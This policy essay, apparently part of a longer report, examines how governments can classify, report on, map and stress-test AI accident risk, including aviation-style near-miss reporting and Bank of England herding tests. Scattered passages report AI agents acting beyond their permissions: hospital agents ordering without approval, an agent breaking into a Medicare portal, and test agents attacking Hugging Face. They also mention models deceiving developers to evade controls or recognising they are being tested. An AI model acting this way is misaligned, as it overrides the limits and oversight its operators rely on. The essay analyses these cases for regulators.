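Sorting AI systems by use identifies those whose mistakes are likely to matter, such as systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. It can be done before there is a system to test, because the firm already knows the intended use. Sorting by computing power can be done even earlier, because a developer can estimate how much a model will need before training begins and before anyone knows how customers will use it.

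Both methods would probably miss the AI agents at the 20 hospitals. Those agents ordered medicine without approval, and when a delivery was late they all hoarded it, leaving five hospitals with none. Annex III does not list buying supplies, and if each agent ran on a model that took 10^24 operations to train, the model would be far below both computing thresholds.

Suppose a bakery uses AI to rank 12 applicants for a Saturday job, and the owner interviews all of them anyway. A mistake in the ranking would do almost no harm, but the software would probably be high-risk under EU law because evaluating job applicants is a listed use. Regulating such software as high-risk may still be sensible, because the provider carries most of the duties and the same product may rank applicants for thousands of employers who do not interview everyone.

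Computing thresholds also include harmless deployments. A model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train is a frontier model in Illinois even if a museum uses it only to translate labels. A threshold can also become too broad as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that the systemic-risk rules would cover about 5 to 15 providers, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. The Illinois General Assembly acknowledges in the findings of a separate bill that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks too.

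### Fixed categories or case-by-case judgement

Fixed categories let a firm find out which rules apply before it spends money on a system, and they impose the same duties on two firms with the same product. Case-by-case judgement can consider the features that make a particular deployment dangerous, but it takes longer. If each judgement took two working days, 100 inspectors would need about a year to judge 10,000 deployments.

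An invented example shows how the costs compare. Suppose 500 of those 10,000 deployments are dangerous. Checking a deployment against a fixed list costs $100, judging its features costs $5,000, and complying with the rules costs $40,000:

| | Fixed list | Case-by-case judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of classifying all deployments | $1 million | $50 million |
| Dangerous deployments covered | 350 | 450 |
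| Harmless deployments covered | 1,500 | 500 |
| Cost of unnecessary compliance | $60 million | $20 million |
| Total of the two costs | $61 million | $70 million |

Case-by-case judgement covers 100 more dangerous deployments for an extra $9 million, or $90,000 each. It is worthwhile if covering a dangerous deployment prevents more than $90,000 of expected harm, beyond the firm's compliance costs. But if compliance cost only $10,000, the extra cost would rise to $390,000 per additional dangerous deployment. Fixed categories therefore suit light duties, such as registering a system, better than expensive ones, such as a full hazard analysis. The example also assumes that inspectors judge features accurately. If they often disagree, as raters using published scales might, case-by-case judgement has less of an advantage.

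Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, as the EU does when it presumes that models above a computing threshold pose systemic risk and lets the Commission designate others. They could do the same for deployments by adding a few factual questions to a list of uses. A firm can easily say whether its system can spend money or delete records without approval, and whether staff can stop it before it does serious damage. A system that can do either without approval, or that staff can't stop in time, would get a closer look even if its use is not on the list.

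The question about spending money would probably identify the hospitals' buying agents. But a hospital that answered truthfully might not know that 19 others had connected similar agents to the same distributor.

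## Finding risk across an economy

An inspector who visited any of the 20 hospitals would find an agent that orders the right medicine from an approved distributor. To foresee the shortage, someone has to combine figures that no single hospital has. The distributor has 3,000 doses, the hospitals need 2,000 a week between them, and each agent orders 100 extra when the price rises. The stock can cover extra orders from ten hospitals, so a shortage becomes possible when an eleventh connects an agent with the same rule, even though that agent would get the same rating as the first.

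Inspecting systems one at a time misses common-cause failures, because each firm may have chosen a good supplier without knowing how many others chose the same one. Regulators therefore need information about many firms at once. They can collect reports of incidents and near misses, map which firms depend on which suppliers, and run stress tests in which many firms face the same problem on the same day.

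### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

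The United States responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and other staff can describe unsafe situations frankly because NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator also agrees not to fine or suspend someone for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

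Pooled reports can reveal a pattern that looks like bad luck in any one place. Suppose an AI model for setting drug doses confuses two patients with similar names about once a year in each of 50 hospitals. Staff at one hospital may catch the mistake and forget it. Someone reading the reports from all 50 would see almost one case a week, perhaps before any patient is harmed.

### Who has to report AI incidents

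The main AI reporting laws work differently. They require companies to report, and mostly only after serious harm:

| | Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
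| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Incidents similar to California's | 72 hours |

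California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU reporting duty covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it is unlikely to produce many reports before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

Many warnings would fall below these thresholds. OpenAI's agent injured nobody when it broke into the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, so California's duty probably would not have covered it unless the agent had also deceived the company. Deception is the California category that comes closest to covering near misses, because it does not require an injury. But deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

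The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, said in October 2026 that firms' incident reporting must include significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the FCA is extending its existing rules on major incidents and has not asked for new powers over AI.

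California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish anonymised summaries. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to give details, but a hospital cannot tell from a summary whether the model that failed is the one it uses. Aviation reports leave out the pilot's name but can still identify the runway. An AI reporting system could similarly hide who made the mistake while naming the model, its version and the kind of task.

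### Recognising a near miss

Maas's doubt that people could recognise AI near misses applies mainly to what happens inside an opaque model. Many near misses happen after the model has given its answer, when a safeguard stops the harm, and these can leave a record. For example, a bank can log a payment that staff cancelled during the holding period, and a power company can log a shutdown command that a fixed limit blocked.

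A regulator could require reports of such events above a certain size, such as any blocked payment of more than $1 million. This would still leave out mistakes that no safeguard caught but that happened to do no harm. For example, a driverless car that runs a red light at an empty junction may create no record of anything unusual.

There could also be too many reports to read. If AI agents across a country take a billion actions a day and safeguards stop one in a million, there would be 1,000 near misses a day. Companies could send daily totals automatically and investigate only the near misses that were serious, unusual or suddenly more common.

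### Six ways AI does harm

For now, researchers rely mostly on press reports. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for CSET, examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identified six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three match the meaning of an AI accident, provided the harm is substantial:

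- **AI failures.** Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Errors in the way it handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of them.
- **Failures of human oversight.** A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English tests taken by immigrants to the UK. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still judged more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.
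- **Integration harm.** A system works as intended but does harm in the setting where people use it. A gunshot detection system in Chicago roughly doubled the number of times police went out to such reports, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

The English tests show why someone has to examine many decisions together. Two reviewers who disagree with the software about one recording may doubt themselves, but a flag rate of 97% is obviously wrong. In Arkansas, the people receiving care complained repeatedly, yet neither the agency nor the software supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to look. A regulator that counted complaints about each algorithm might have noticed the problem sooner.

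Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48 cases, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built a harmful one, because outsiders did not know which model was involved. She recommends mandatory reporting partly to fill gaps like this.

The sample cannot show that AI failures cause 45% of all harm from AI. Hoffmann warns that the database probably underrepresents integration harm because journalists write about striking events. The same problem weakens her conclusion that harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities. Her cases show that simple systems can do serious harm, but these systems may appear often because organisations have used them for longer and in more places. Harm per use could still correlate strongly with capability.

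### Why counts do not give an accident rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

**Reports = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported**

An invented example shows how misleading the total can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses | 1 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Incidents | 100 | 250 |
| Share reported | 10% | 40% |
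| Reports | 10 | 100 |

Reports of AI incidents can rise tenfold even as each use becomes half as risky. If actual incidents rise from 100 to 250 over the same period, people still suffer more harm in total, so a regulator needs to know both the number of incidents and the rate per use. The AI Incident Database had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025, including 279 from that year. Hoffmann suggests the surge may mean prevention is falling short, but wider use or closer press attention could also explain it.

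Aviation regulators can calculate accident rates because airlines and air traffic controllers count flights and flying hours. AI developers and cloud companies hold the closest equivalent data, such as how many tasks their agents complete in each industry. A regulator with the power to demand those totals could calculate incidents per task without seeing what any customer asked the agent to do. It would also need to audit a sample of firms to estimate how many incidents go unreported.

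### Mapping use and suppliers

A map of AI use can reveal a dangerous dependence before it causes an incident. This kind of mapping is most advanced in finance. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 countries and beyond, published a report on monitoring AI. The report discussed indicators for dependence on outside suppliers, firms' tendency to trade alike, cyber risk, and weaknesses in models and data. The Board also found that monitoring was still at an early stage and that regulators lacked data and common definitions.

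To judge dependence on a supplier, a regulator has to know how critical the service is, how many firms share it, and how easily they could replace it. The Bank of England and the FCA collected some of this information in their fourth survey of AI in UK finance, which they published in October 2026. These are the main results, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026):

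| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Firms using AI | 86% |
| Firms that have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Firms that give agents broad autonomy | 2% |
| Outside suppliers' share of the most important AI systems | 53% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of cloud and computing relationships | 79% |
| Three largest suppliers' share of relationships for access to AI models | 54% |

Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to make trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. In 2026, agents reacting to one another were therefore mostly a future problem, but dependence on shared suppliers was already a problem. Firms described many of their cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving one.

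Only 24% of the firms said they understood outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. A firm that relies on such assurances may not know that two of its suppliers use the same model.

The survey has other gaps. It went to firms that regulators already supervise, and the results describe those that replied, not the whole sector. Only 105 of the 196 respondents completed the full survey, which supplied most of the detailed findings. Legal 500 also cautions against comparing the 86% with the 75% who used AI in 2024, because the mix of firms and the questions changed. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 62% of the most important systems, so the totals depend heavily on whether those ten answered accurately. But inspectors could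 also check most of the important systems by visiting just those firms.

A supplier's share of relationships doesn't show how much would stop working if it failed. One bank may use a cloud company to store old emails while another uses it to process every payment, and each counts as one relationship. Asking firms only about their direct suppliers can also miss a dependence those suppliers share. Suppose 100 firms buy fraud detection software from five vendors, with 20 firms using each. If four of the vendors build their software on the same AI model, one fault in that model could affect 80 firms.

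Regulators can find such dependencies by asking vendors which models they use. EU law already requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. In most other industries nobody keeps a comparable list, and surveying every hospital or factory would be slow. It may be easier to ask a few AI and cloud companies how many customers they have in each industry. These companies would want protection for their customer lists, and the regulator would need legal power to require an answer. Any resulting map of dependencies should also stay confidential, since attackers could use it to choose which supplier to target.

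### The UK's plans for stress tests

A map can show that 80 firms share a model, but not what would happen if that model failed. Stress tests address this by giving many firms the same hypothetical crisis and combining their responses.

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the Bank of England and the FCA run stress tests specifically for AI. The committee criticised regulators for taking a "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

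Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April, rejecting the criticism but agreeing that stress tests were valuable (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its operational tests and working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents might "herd", or all buy or sell together. She did not promise a separate AI stress test or give a date for one.

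The Bank and the industry have since run or announced several related exercises:

- **Private markets.** A test that the Bank launched before the committee reported includes a scenario, set out in June, in which costly energy and scarce hardware slow the development of AI. This tests AI as an investment, not the behaviour of AI systems.
- **A cloud outage.** In October, an industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).
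- **Simultaneous incidents.** The Bank scheduled an exercise for December on how financial authorities would coordinate if several incidents involving advanced AI happened at once.
- **Cyber and operational resilience.** The Bank's 2027 test of how firms recover from disruption will include a scenario involving advanced AI.

The last two focus on cyber incidents, many of which would be deliberate attacks. They are still relevant to accidents, because a bank has to restore payments whether a criminal or a faulty update stopped them. But none of the four examines whether trading agents would herd. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that officials were considering AI as one option for the Bank's next system-wide test but had not decided.

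### What an AI stress test would specify

A test for herding could use the format of the Bank of England's private markets exercise. The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* describes two rounds. In the first, 46 firms say how they would respond to the scenario. The Bank then tells them how the market as a whole responded, and they answer again.

Suppose ten investment funds each hold £2 billion of the same kind of bond. Six use trading agents that run on the same AI model, and the other four do not. The regulator has to specify four things.

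The regulator assumes a shock in which bond prices fall by 2% in a morning. It also has to assume how prices react to sales. In this example, buyers absorb £300 million of sales in half an hour without any effect on the price, and each further £300 million lowers it by another percentage point.

**The shared model.** Each of the six funds runs the shock through a copy of its agent, while the other four say what they would do. In the second round, the regulator tells all ten how far prices fell in the first:

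| | One fund tested alone | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in price that funds respond to | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Sales by the six funds with the shared model | £200 million (one fund) | £1.2 billion | £2.1 billion |
| Sales by the other four funds | – | None | £300 million |
| Sales beyond what buyers absorb | None | £900 million | £2.1 billion |
| Total fall in price | 2% | 5% | 9% |

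When one fund's agent is tested alone, it sells £200 million, which buyers absorb easily, so the agent looks harmless. When the six agents respond together, a 2% fall becomes a 5% fall, and further selling in response takes it to 9%.

The size of the fall depends on how quickly staff react. Suppose the second-round sales are spread evenly over half an hour and every fund's staff pause trading after ten minutes. By then, the funds have sold £800 million, of which buyers have absorbed £100 million. The remaining £700 million lowers the price by about 2.3 percentage points, so the total fall is 4.3% instead of 9%. The regulator can repeat the test with an automatic halt for the whole market. Breeden said in June that the Bank was considering such circuit breakers, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

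This part of the test checks each fund's fallback if the shared model stays off for the rest of the day. The fund must show that its staff can still make essential trades and pay investors who want their money back. A fund whose backup is another product built on the same model fails this part.

The falls in price depend entirely on what the test assumes about buyers. If buyers could absorb £1.2 billion in half an hour, the first-round sales would not move the price and would not trigger a second round. A regulator should therefore repeat the test with several assumptions about buyers and look for the point at which a small shock starts to grow.

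This kind of test has an advantage over an ordinary stress test because a fund can run its actual agent, whereas a human trader can only predict how they would behave in a crisis. The result may still be wrong if the agent recognises that it is being tested, or if its supplier later updates the model. Because the funds answer in rounds, the test could also miss effects that appear only when agents trade with one another continuously. The Chinese article describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which trading programs could manipulate prices without communicating. To look for this, the regulator would have to run the agents together in one simulated market.

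Funds would have to share their agents, or at least the agents' responses, so they would need assurance that competitors could not see either. The Bank publishes only combined results from its system-wide tests. It would also need to include firms it doesn't regulate. Some of these may agree to take part, as private investment firms did in the current exercise.

The AI company that supplies the shared model is harder to include. The UK has a regime for overseeing "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but it applies only to companies the Treasury designates. The Treasury had designated none by April 2026. The committee wanted it to add the major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year, and criticised it for not committing to do so, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).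 Until the Treasury designates the supplier, a regulator can ask the funds to cope without the model for a day, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to find out whether the model could be repaired in that time.

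## Acting early or waiting for evidence

The UK Treasury could bring the major AI suppliers under supervision now, or wait until a failure shows which of them matter most. The British scholar David Collingridge explained the drawbacks of both choices in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, a government could easily change it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because firms and their customers have built too much around the technology.

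Suppose, as an invented example, that an independent cut-off switch costs $1,000 if a developer builds it into an AI system and $20,000 if someone has to add it later. Firms will install 50,000 systems over the next five years, and there is a 20% chance that all of them will need the switch. Building the switches in from the start costs $50 million. Waiting has a 20% chance of costing $1 billion, which averages out to $200 million. Acting early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the switches is above 5%, even before counting the accidents they might prevent in the meantime.

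### Exceptions to the dilemma

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. It concludes that the dilemma is real but that governments have often overcome it.

One reason to act early is that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Nobody can fully predict how the chemical plant's model will behave, but engineers know what chlorine does to people and how to contain it. Several risk factors for AI accidents are familiar too. Trading firms learned the danger of excessive speed from Knight Capital's trading losses, and cloud customers learned the danger of relying on a shared supplier from AWS outages.

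Regulators can also build in precautions without understanding every possible failure. The article cites civil aviation and nuclear power as successful examples. Both have relatively few sites or standard designs, competent operators, and wide agreement that safety matters, so regulators could require several layers of protection. The article includes the caveat that a few decades may be too short to judge the risk of very rare disasters.

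AI as a whole lacks these advantages. The article lists it among technologies that are hard to control because one name covers many activities with different risks. But a power plant regulator only has to oversee AI at a limited number of sites, which it already has the authority to inspect.

### The argument for acting before AI is pervasive

Arnold and Toner argued in 2021 that it would be too late to start addressing accidents once AI was everywhere. They expected AI to spread through the economy despite its flaws because of competition and the technology's benefits. They also warned that even if later versions were safer, the models of 2020 could still be in use decades later, just as airlines, stock exchanges and government agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language first used in 1960.

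COBOL's survival does not show that old programs go unchanged, because COBOL is a language and programmers can keep rewriting the programs they write in it. Knight Capital's Power Peg is a better example, since it was still on the firm's servers nine years after the firm stopped using it. Many firms now rent their AI models over the internet, and the supplier can withdraw an old model even if those firms want to keep it. By contrast, a model inside a hospital scanner might last as long as the scanner.

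The changes a firm makes to adopt an AI model may outlast the model. A hospital that uses software to read its scans and dismisses its radiologists can replace the software in a day, but training new radiologists takes years.

"Too late" is also too strong as a general rule. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before requiring cleaner ones, and still brought much of the pollution under control. Acting late works when the early harm is limited or repairable, but it does not help people who die in the first accident.

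### How far adoption has gone

The premise that AI will spread is the easiest to check. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks:

| Survey date | Use the question covered | Firms saying yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
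| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Late September to early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| Late October 2026 | Any business function | 24.2% |

The first two figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the May figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the jump in November 2025 reflects the broader question, not a sudden rush to use AI. The older question could also mislead in the other direction. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used it to argue that adoption had stopped growing, shortly before the new series began to climb steadily.

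The small fall in October may also be due to a change in the survey's wording. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the survey now does so, with a note giving the old name. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% between surveys, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

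Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that a recent average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. But most use is limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI around the end of 2025 did so in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

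Figures for critical infrastructure are much less informative. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share of US health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026. That is a rise of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for all firms, whose figures in the table come from the same source. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau reported a share of 33.9% for finance and insurance. But these figures count a hospital that uses AI to write letters the same way as one that uses it to set drug doses. The UK's survey of financial firms was more useful because it also covered how much autonomy firms gave their AI agents.

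Firms can also tell regulators what they plan to do. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. Their 2023 forecasts were too high. A regulator that asked hospitals which permissions they planned to give AI agents next year might get a similarly useful answer.

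### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case against hurrying in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a better model does little good or harm until someone turns it into a product and organisations change how they work to use it. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Arnold and Toner also cite electricity, which took until 1925, 45 years after Edison's light bulb patent, to reach half of US homes. They conclude there is still time to prepare, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that regulators can learn as AI spreads.

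Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop because each stage had to be safe enough to allow the next. When something goes wrong, regulators can respond, as they did after the Flash Crash by introducing new circuit breakers.

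One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also supports acting early. A tool from the medical software company Epic predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One problem was that the model based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little use for an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a reason hospitals adopt complex models slowly, but hospitals had adopted this one before anyone found the fault.

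Concern about safety may also slow AI adoption less in the wider economy than they suggest. The Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* reports that among US firms with no plans to use AI, the most common reason was that it did not apply to their work, and only about 20% had safety concerns. However, those firms include many shops and restaurants, so the figure is weak evidence about power plants.

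The incidents of 2026 count especially against the essay's view that risk comes mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gives it access to important ones. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test and took access that nobody had given them, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against such attacks.

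Gradual adoption can also mislead regulators, because experience with a technology at its current scale may not reveal problems that appear at a larger one. Waymo expanded over many years, and its procedure for dark traffic lights worked until a large power cut affected a large fleet.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice holds up better than their forecast. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks. Their suggestions include giving software only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and having it default to a safe state when it fails. Narrower access could have stopped the Hugging Face attack, and a safe default could have kept Waymo's cars out of the way of ambulances.

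### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. For example, if a supplier replaces a model after six months, the results of a two-year study of that model would arrive after it was no longer sold. Waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting too soon can entrench a measure that does not work.

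Collingridge's dilemma is about technology becoming hard to change, while the evidence dilemma also covers policies becoming hard to change. In the earlier example, suppose the first design of the cut-off switch has only a one in five chance of working, and firms would have to replace it if it failed. The chance that the switches are necessary and the early design works is then 20% × 20%, or 4%. That is below the 5% threshold, so waiting is slightly cheaper, at $200 million compared with $210 million for acting early.

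Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can know such probabilities, because there is no record of similar events to base them on. That is a good reason not to rely on a figure of exactly 4%. But a regulator may still be able to judge whether the chance is far above or far below 5%, and if it is close to 5%, the choice between acting and waiting matters less.

### Choosing steps that are easy to reverse

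Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked at how quickly a mistake would come to light and how much it would cost to put right. Policies differ in the same way:

| Step | What it takes to undo a mistake | What regulators learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting near misses | Changing a form or a threshold | Which safeguards are stopping harm |
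| Shutdown drills | Holding fewer, or different ones | How quickly staff respond |
| A register of deployments | Closing it, though leaked data stay public | Which firms share a supplier |
| A temporary pause | Letting it expire, with the lost months as the cost | Only what researchers test during the pause |
| A fixed technical rule | Rebuilding and retesting equipment | How well one design works |
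| A permanent ban | Repealing the law and rebuilding lost skills | Almost nothing about the banned use |

The first three steps are good choices when evidence is scarce, because they are easy to reverse and produce the evidence needed to justify a stricter rule. Narayanan and Kapoor also support reporting requirements and early warning systems, which they think would help however AI develops. They are warier of fixed legal categories. If the law recognises only fully automated decisions and decisions that a person approves, firms have little reason to develop better kinds of oversight between the two.

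A narrow pause can be reversed. In the early 1970s, biologists suspended some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because a few experts feared a catastrophic release. They assessed the risk, then resumed the experiments under stricter laboratory rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that such research was easier to control than a product on sale, because there were few researchers and they depended largely on public money.

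Even a policy that looks easy to reverse can be hard to repeal, because firms that profit from it will defend it. An expiry date helps because the government then has to justify keeping the policy.

Easily reversible steps may also be too weak. A register of deployments, for example, would not prevent a chlorine release at the chemical plant. Where the first accident could kill many people, a binding rule is worth having early, and the regulator can make the rule easier to correct by specifying the result instead of the design. It could require that no single software error can release chlorine, and let each plant decide how to ensure this.

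### The four recommendations of 2021

Arnold and Toner made four recommendations to US policymakers, and governments have acted on all of them to some extent.

They asked the government to consider a national collection of reports on AI accidents and near misses. The EU, California and New York have since passed reporting laws, but these mostly cover serious harm and do not create a single national collection.

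Their second recommendation was more funding for safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry spent on AI in 2021. A defence law passed shortly before had called for federal investment in "trustworthy AI" but didn't specify an amount. The field has grown since then, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it has produced many ideas for controlling AI. They think researchers still give too little attention to what happens after AI is released, including how people actually misuse it.

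Arnold and Toner also wanted standards and a national testbed, where companies and agencies could test their systems on shared data. The US standards agency, NIST, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. There is still no accepted test of whether an AI system is safe, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature".

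The fourth recommendation was to work across borders, possibly including with China. Governments meeting at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. The report lists China among them, but not the United States. It gives these governments a common account of the evidence, but makes no policy recommendations and does not commit them to act.
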